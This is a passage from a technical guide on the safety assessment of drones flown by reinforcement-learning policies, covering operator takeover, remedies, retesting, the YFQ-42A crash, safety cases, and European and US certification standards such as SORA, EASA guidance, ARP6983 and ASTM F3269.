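A person on the ground can notice problems that the software misses, but usually can't save an aircraft from an obstacle a few metres away. DroneLife (2016) reports a field study in which participants took about 15 seconds on average to react to an approaching aircraft. Pilots and non-pilots took nearly the same time. The forest quadrotor would fly 225 m in that time at top speed.

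This reaction time may be enough for distant traffic. The non-pilots generally noticed the other aircraft one to two nautical miles away. An aircraft approaching a hovering drone at 100 knots takes 36 seconds to cover one nautical mile, which leaves the operator about 21 seconds to move the drone after reacting. Among trees, the drone has to protect itself without waiting for a person to react. The study tested reactions to traffic rather than takeovers from a failed policy, so a team should measure takeover time with its own displays and controls.

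Supervising several drones can add delay. Aerospace America reports that NASA research points to limits on how many aircraft one person can monitor. Suppose a supervisor oversees 20 drones, each drone raises one alarm an hour, and each alarm takes two minutes to handle. The supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so roughly two in three alarms arrive while the supervisor is still handling another. Halving the false alarms could therefore improve the response to real ones, even if the supervisor reacts no faster.

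The takeover procedure should first put the aircraft into a state it can maintain without help, such as a hover in clear air. The display can then show what triggered the alarm, which controller is flying and how much time remains. For the forest quadrotor, the supervisor might have two minutes to choose between another route and a return to the pad. If the supervisor doesn't answer or the data link fails, the aircraft should start its return while it still has enough battery to reach the pad.

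## Turning findings into design changes and approval evidence

A team can act on a finding by adding a monitor or filter, removing the danger from the design, retraining the policy, restricting where and when the aircraft flies, or relying on people to follow a procedure. A monitor or filter isn't always the best of these. Whichever it chooses, the team then needs evidence that the change worked, and an authority may want to see that evidence before the aircraft flies.

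### Choosing a remedy

Safety engineers usually prefer remedies that work even if nobody notices the danger in time. In the forest quadrotor's unsafe release, for example, software drops the package while a walker is underneath. A 2 kg package that falls 4 m lands at about 9 m/s with 78 joules of kinetic energy. Lowering it on a line at 0.5 m/s reduces that energy to 0.25 joules.

| Remedy, in order of preference | Example | What it depends on | When it makes sense |
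|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Lower the package on a line and release it on the ground | The line stays clear of branches | Whenever the mission allows it |
| Add a guard | A separate thermal camera blocks the release if it detects a person | The camera has a clear view | When software can detect the remaining danger in time |
| Retrain | Show the person detector more walkers half hidden by leaves | The new examples resemble real walkers | When tests reveal a specific weakness |
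| Narrow the operating limits | Deliver only to fenced sites | Someone keeps the gate shut | When some conditions are acceptable, or until a better remedy is ready |
| Rely on procedures and training | The recipient checks that the area is clear | The recipient looks every time | For risks that the other remedies leave |

Retraining ranks below adding a guard because engineers can check a guard separately and keep it when the policy changes. But a guard can't make up for a bad policy. ASTM's runtime assurance standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), advises designers against using runtime assurance to compensate for poor design of the function it protects.

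The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a guard misses one dangerous command in 1,000, independently of the policy's errors. If the policy fails in 45% of encounters with trees, both fail in about 45 of every 100,000 encounters. If retraining cuts the policy's failure rate to 1%, both fail in about 1 of every 100,000.

Teams also can't always apply remedies in order of preference, because operating limits can change the same day while a new release mechanism may take months. A sensible team restricts flights first and lifts the restriction when the better remedy has passed its tests. Late in a project, only the cheaper remedies may be left, which is why the XQ-58A team advised doing the analysis during design.

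Every mitigation also needs its own rows in the failure mode worksheet, because it can introduce new failures. For example, a tether that protects pedestrians can snag on a branch and pull the aircraft down.

### One finding from hazard to remaining risk

Traceability means a reader can follow a finding from the loss it might cause to the change that addressed it, and back again. The record below traces the weak avoidance commands that Senczyszyn and colleagues found in wind. The hazard, the unsafe control action and the first test result come from their work, and the rest is invented.

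| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft comes within 0.25 m of an obstacle |
| Unsafe control action | Avoidance command is too weak |
| Loss scenario | A 9 m/s wind pushes the aircraft towards a trunk, and training included too little wind |
| Evidence | 9 failures in 20 simulated runs |
| Requirement | In winds of up to 9 m/s, fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 breaks the margin |
| Immediate change | No flights among trees |
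| Permanent changes | Speed limit of 5 m/s among trees; wind and a separation penalty in training |
| Retest | 2 breaches in 10,000 new encounters; no breaches in the stored failures |
| Remaining risk | At 95% confidence, up to 6.3 breaches in 10,000 encounters |

The immediate change stops all flights among trees. A wind limit alone would not have been enough, because the original policy broke the margin even in still air. The speed limit, a change to the mission design, reduces the braking distance from 22.5 m to 2.5 m whatever the policy has learned, but the aircraft then spends three times as long among the trees and uses more battery.

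The retest satisfies the requirement, but the requirement is too weak. If a delivery involves 40 encounters with trees, up to 2.5% of deliveries could include a breach. If one breach in 20 ends in a collision, that could mean one collision in about 800 deliveries. The team should have started with an acceptable collision rate per delivery and used it to calculate the breach limit per encounter. A limit of one collision in 100,000 deliveries would allow only one breach in 200,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the team would need 600,000 encounters without a breach to show that the system meets that limit.

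A guard that stopped 99% of the collisions would lower the upper estimate to one collision in about 80,000 deliveries, which still misses the target. The guard also has to fail for different reasons than the policy does, and a braking filter that uses the same lidar may not.

#### What a trace can follow in a neural network

In ordinary avionics software, engineers link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither practice works for neural networks. Nobody can link a requirement to particular weights, and a single test case can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

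The trace therefore has to cover data and versions, and should identify the trained network, the reward formula, the simulator, the training conditions and the tests. If a crash investigator asks why the policy turned weakly in wind, the team can then check which winds the training included. The team should likewise measure coverage by flight conditions, such as wind from each direction at each speed, instead of by neurons.

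### RL-STPA's feedback step

In RL-STPA, a hazard found in testing can lead to an operating limit or a change in training. In an example from Senczyszyn and colleagues, a team whose policy lands badly in wind might vary the wind more during training, penalise fast touchdowns, or raise the wind strength in stages. The team then returns to the mission phases and tests again, repeating the cycle until the policy meets every safety criterion.

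For the forest quadrotor, the researchers first proposed a wind limit of 4.5 m/s. To make the policy more widely usable, they added training stages after the original 20 million time steps, with 3 million steps at each wind level. They also changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles, because the policy had not kept to the 0.25 m limit. Their tests had scored breaches with a penalty that rose from 0 at the limit to 5 at contact. Whether a penalty of that size changes behaviour in training depends on how much reward the policy can gain by flying closer to obstacles.

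The April 2026 paper omits the results of this retraining for space. In an earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

The rise is plausible, since the original training included few such disturbances. But the number of runs behind the 95% isn't in the slides. If it was 20, as in the original tests, the policy succeeded 19 times instead of 11. If the policy hadn't improved, a gap that large would occur in about one of every 120 comparisons, so the improvement would probably be real. Its size would remain uncertain, because 19 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 75%. With 950 successes in 1,000 runs, the lower limit would be about 93%.

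The slides and the paper also report different baseline results. The slides give the 55% for "heavy wind", while the paper gives 55% for medium wind (9 m/s) and 40% for heavy wind (18 m/s). The slides say the aircraft kept its minimum separation in the baseline test, but the paper says it did not. It is therefore unclear which wind the 95% refers to, or whether a run that breached the minimum separation could still count as a "success".

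To trust the figure, an engineer would need the wind speed, the number of runs and the closest distance in each run. The comparison should test the old and new policies with the same trees, winds and starting positions, and should include winds that were not training stages. A policy trained for 3 million steps at exactly 9 m/s might do well at that wind speed and badly in a gusting 7 m/s crosswind.

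Repeating the training from several random starting points would help explain the result, because the same training setup can produce a good policy once and a poor one the next time. It would also help to train one policy with only the wind stages and another with only the separation penalty, because the slides attribute the result to the wind stages, but the project also changed the reward.

### Testing old failures again

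Retraining can make a policy worse, as it did with Lee's, so the team has to repeat the old tests on every new version. A new version can fail in new ways even when its average performance improves.

Suppose a team keeps 1,000 test cases, of which the old policy fails 50 and the retrained one fails 30. If the old policy passed 20 of those 30, retraining has repaired 40 failures and created 20 new ones. Even though the total fell, the team has to examine the 20 new failures individually, because one of them might involve a walker while all 40 repairs involved thin branches.

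Each stored case should record the positions of the trees, the wind at every step, the sensor errors and the aircraft's starting state. A replay repeats these conditions rather than the original flight, because the new policy will soon leave the old flight path. A pass shows only that the policy survived those conditions once, so the underlying weakness may remain.

The team should make variants of every old failure, for example by moving a tree 20 cm or turning the wind by 10°. Some variants can go into training, but the rest should be kept for testing, or the policy may simply memorize the test cases. The team also needs to test on a fresh random sample of scenarios, because old failures can't reveal a new kind of mistake.

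The same discipline applies to changes outside training. Under the European approach that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, a team that changes the computer running the network must do an impact analysis to decide which evidence to renew. Developers must also show that converting the network for the onboard computer has not made it behave worse. A faster version of the quadrotor's network that rounds numbers more coarsely therefore needs testing as a new version, even without retraining.

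### The loss of a YFQ-42A

Some findings come from accidents. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. General Atomics builds this uncrewed jet for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to fly semi-autonomous aircraft alongside crewed fighters. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. The company announced the return to flight on 21 May, about six weeks after the crash.

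The fault was in the autopilot, which had the wrong aircraft weight, and not in a learned policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying and is separate from the mission software, or "AI pilot", that other companies were developing. Even a perfect AI pilot could not have relied on the autopilot with that error.

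The autopilot was new, however, and had some of the same evidence problems as a newly trained policy. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the company's standard autopilot had 9.3 million flight hours on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The new one, designed for fighter-like turns, had about 43 flights. Even 43 flights without an accident would be consistent with a loss rate of up to about 7% per flight. The older autopilot's record offered little reassurance because the new software did a different job.

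Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash validated a decision to accept risk in acquisition and testing "instead of operational risk". He described the programme as set up to learn, even by "failing forward".

Helfrich's defence has some merit, because losing an uncrewed aircraft in a desert test is better than discovering the same fault in service, where it could end a mission or kill someone. But it justifies a test only if the risk to people stays low and the team couldn't have found the fault more cheaply on the ground. It is unclear from the public statements whether a simulation with deliberately wrong weights would have exposed the fault. Helfrich is also responsible for the programme, so his judgement isn't independent.

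Flights have continued since, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Releasing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and balance in flight, so the firing was a relevant test of the general function, but one success can't show that the correction works for every load.

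A delivery team can use the findings from the accident to help prevent a similar one. The forest quadrotor's weight depends on a package that someone else packed. Before climbing away, the aircraft could hover 1 m above the pad for two seconds and compare its thrust with the declared weight. If the two differ by more than 5%, it would land. The team should also find every other function that uses the declared weight, such as the landing check and the estimate of remaining battery life, because a wrong weight could cause errors in all of them.

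### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In addition to test reports, it has to include the reasons those tests support the claim, the assumptions they rely on, and what happens if an assumption fails.

Burton turns the conditional promise behind such an argument into a measurable target. In simplified notation, it is

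$$P\big(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\big)\geq AC$$

For inputs that satisfy the assumptions *A*, the output *M*(*i*) now has to meet the guarantee *G* with a probability of at least *AC*, the acceptance criterion, rather than every time. This probability weights each input by how often it occurs in operation, which nobody knows exactly. Burton argues that testing the failure rate will typically not be enough by itself.

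Engineers can further strengthen the argument by testing known weaknesses directly, measuring how well safeguards stop the policy's errors from becoming dangerous, and limiting how errors cluster. Suppose the quadrotor's lidar software misses a trunk in 1% of readings. If the misses are independent, isolated ones will hardly affect the flight, and five in a row will occur about once in 10 billion sequences. But if the software misses every reading of one wet black trunk, the aircraft flies into the tree, even though the average may still be 1%. Burton's guarantees can therefore include a maximum number of successive errors.

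For the quadrotor, the main claim might be that deliveries on one named route, in dry daylight and winds of up to 9 m/s, cause fewer than one collision in 100,000 flights. To support this, the team would argue that the policy rarely violates the margin, that the guard prevents most of the remaining dangers, and that the aircraft stays within those operating limits. Evidence for the last claim might include a wind sensor, a rule for turning back, and tests in which the wind rises halfway through a flight.

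If the evidence is insufficient, the team repeats the cycle. Burton expects that in many applications, developers will be able to make a convincing argument only by requiring less of the learned system. The quadrotor's team might have to avoid flying on windy days or take a longer route around the densest trees.

### Who accepts the evidence

In Europe, the answer depends on the risk of the operation. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the usual method for drone flights in the middle category of European rules, between low-risk flights and those that need full certification. JARUS is an international group of aviation authorities. Its method has ten steps:

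1. Describe the operation.
2. Rate the risk to people on the ground.
3. Adjust that rating for measures that reduce the risk.
4. Rate the risk of meeting other aircraft.
5. Adjust that rating for measures planned before the flight.
6. Set requirements for avoiding other aircraft during the flight.
7. Combine the results into one of six Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAIL).
8. Decide how reliably the aircraft must stay out of neighbouring areas.
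9. Identify the safety objectives for that level.
10. Assemble the evidence in a Comprehensive Safety Portfolio.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5, with some changes, in September 2025. This version is an accepted way to comply with the drone rules, not a law. Authorities have set their own transition dates. Traficom (2026), the Finnish agency, has required version 2.5 for new applications since 31 March 2026.

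EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) explains who examines the design:

| Level | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|
| SAIL I to III | The national authority may collect evidence through the operator, mostly as declarations |
| SAIL IV | The designer needs a design verification report from EASA |
| SAIL V and VI | The aircraft needs a type certificate |

Each measure also has a level of robustness. At the low level, a declaration is enough, but the applicant must still have any evidence the method requires, and the authority may inspect it later. At the medium level, the declaration must refer to the evidence, and the applicant should give that evidence to the authority during the application unless they used a method EASA has published. At the high level, the authority or a third party must verify the evidence before the authority authorises the flights.

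With a declaration, an aircraft can therefore fly before any outsider has read the safety case. A learned policy's weaknesses are hard to spot from a description, so an outside review is worthwhile even when the rules don't require one.

The method also needs good local knowledge. EASA warns that census-based maps typically mark recreational areas as unpopulated, although many people may be there at certain times. A team that relied on such a map for a forest full of weekend walkers would place the quadrotor in too low a risk class.

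### Rules for the learned function

None of SORA's ten steps is specific to machine learning. Regulators and industry groups are writing separate rules for it, most of which were unfinished as of December 2026.

#### EASA's proposals

EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI into four levels. At Level 0 the AI automates information with no link to decisions, at Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. A quadrotor that must avoid trees faster than any supervisor can react is probably at Level 3 for that function.

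In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. According to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning. It therefore doesn't cover a Level 3 policy trained by reinforcement learning, because both the level and the training method are outside its scope.

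In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. The guidance is still under development, so a team can use it to prepare for a discussion with EASA but can't treat compliance with it as approval.

The second issue of the concept paper shows what kind of evidence to expect. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants must:

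- define performance measures and check them on independent data that reflect real operations
- put a number on how well the results should carry over to new inputs
- set and verify requirements for the quality of the data
- document how they produced each version of the model
- provide explanations suited to engineers and to users

Until final rules exist, EASA handles early applications through special conditions, which it sets for individual projects.

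#### ARP6983 and ED-324

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing one standard under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. It would add a development process for machine learning to the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The earlier target was June.

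The draft first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that are trained offline by supervised learning and don't change in service. It excludes the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure would have catastrophic or hazardous effects. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and if it results in level A or B, they can't use the standard.

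Whether the standard covers a policy depends on how the policy was trained, regardless of how well it flies. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until the standard's second issue, and EUROCAE plans to report by the end of June 2027 on what the standard lacks for it. Behaviour cloning fits a network to labelled examples, so a cloned policy could arguably qualify now.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a related concern, that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for, among other things, the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

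The FAA works case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, where failures have only minor effects, and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement is a useful precedent for the form of the evidence, but this function carries much less risk than steering an aircraft around trees.

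#### ASTM F3269

The runtime assurance standard, F3269-21, is voluntary and already in force. It accepts that developers may be unable to assure a complex function by traditional methods, and relies on the parts around that function for safety. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor watches for danger, a switch selects what controls the aircraft, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. The standard's mandatory requirements include the following, shown with a test for the quadrotor.

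| Requirement | Test or evidence for the quadrotor |
|---|---|
| Develop these parts to the level of assurance that the safety assessment sets | Review and test the braking code to that level |
| Check all data for consistency | Compare lidar distance with the aircraft's motion |
| Account for every delay from sensor reading to completed recovery | Measure detection, switching, motor response and braking together |
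| Prevent harmful jolts when control changes | Switch in the middle of the policy's hardest turn |
| Have exactly one source of commands at all times | Interrupt the switch while it is changing over |
| Detect and handle failures of the guard's own parts | Stop the monitor program in flight |
| Use the guard only where it has coverage | Block flights outside the conditions in which monitoring and recovery both work |

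Coverage has an exact meaning. ASTM defines it as

$$D_{\text{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\Big)$$

where each *D*_RF is the set of conditions in which engineers have assured a recovery function, and each *D*_M is the corresponding set for a monitor. Suppose the quadrotor's monitor works in dry air with winds of up to 12 m/s, while its braking works in rain or dry air with winds of up to 9 m/s. The guard covers only dry air with winds of up to 9 m/s, and the team can claim no protection from it elsewhere.

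The 2021 edition also aims to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which suits a policy that engineers retrain often. Engineers still need to retest the policy after retraining, because a worse policy would trigger the guard more often and from more difficult positions.

For the ordinary software around the policy, teams can use ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), which addresses a concern that conventional requirements can be excessive for low-risk drones. Whichever standard they use, they should ask the authority early whether it will accept the result.

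### A checklist for finishing the analysis

A team can never be certain that its list of failures is complete, so the analysis counts as finished when the evidence supports a decision about a stated use. These questions draw partly on those that EASA suggests authorities ask applicants. If any answer is no, the team should do the missing work or narrow the claim.

- **Scope:** Does the analysis state what the aircraft must not do, as well as its route, weather, speed and load? Does it include the ground station, the data link and the people involved?
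- **Version:** Does every result identify the policy, simulator and sensor software that produced it, and are these the versions that will fly?
- **Search:** Has the team considered bad inputs, wrong goals and wrong actions, and examined each command for all four ways in which it could be unsafe? Did the latest round of searching find no new kind of severe failure?
- **Tracing:** Can an outsider follow each severe finding to a requirement, a change and a retest, or to a written reason for leaving it alone?
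- **Rates:** Does each failure rate come with its number of runs, its conditions and its uncertainty? Has the team converted it into harm per flight?
- **Simulator:** Do real flights near the operating limits match the simulator's predictions closely enough for the margins that the team relies on?
- **Retesting:** Since the last change, has the policy faced the old failures, variants kept out of training and a fresh random sample?
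- **Guards:** Has the team measured missed alarms, false alarms and the full time to recover, including cases in which the guard and the policy receive the same false reading?
- **Limits:** Can the aircraft or its operator detect when it is about to leave its approved conditions, and does it have a tested response?
- **People:** Can the person who is supposed to intervene do so in the time available, with the information on the display?
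- **Challenge:** Has someone with no stake in the launch tried to disprove the safety case?
- **Acceptance:** Has a named person with the authority to stop the flights accepted the remaining risk in writing?
- **Service:** Does the team know which events will ground the aircraft, who will investigate them, and how the findings will get back into the worksheet?
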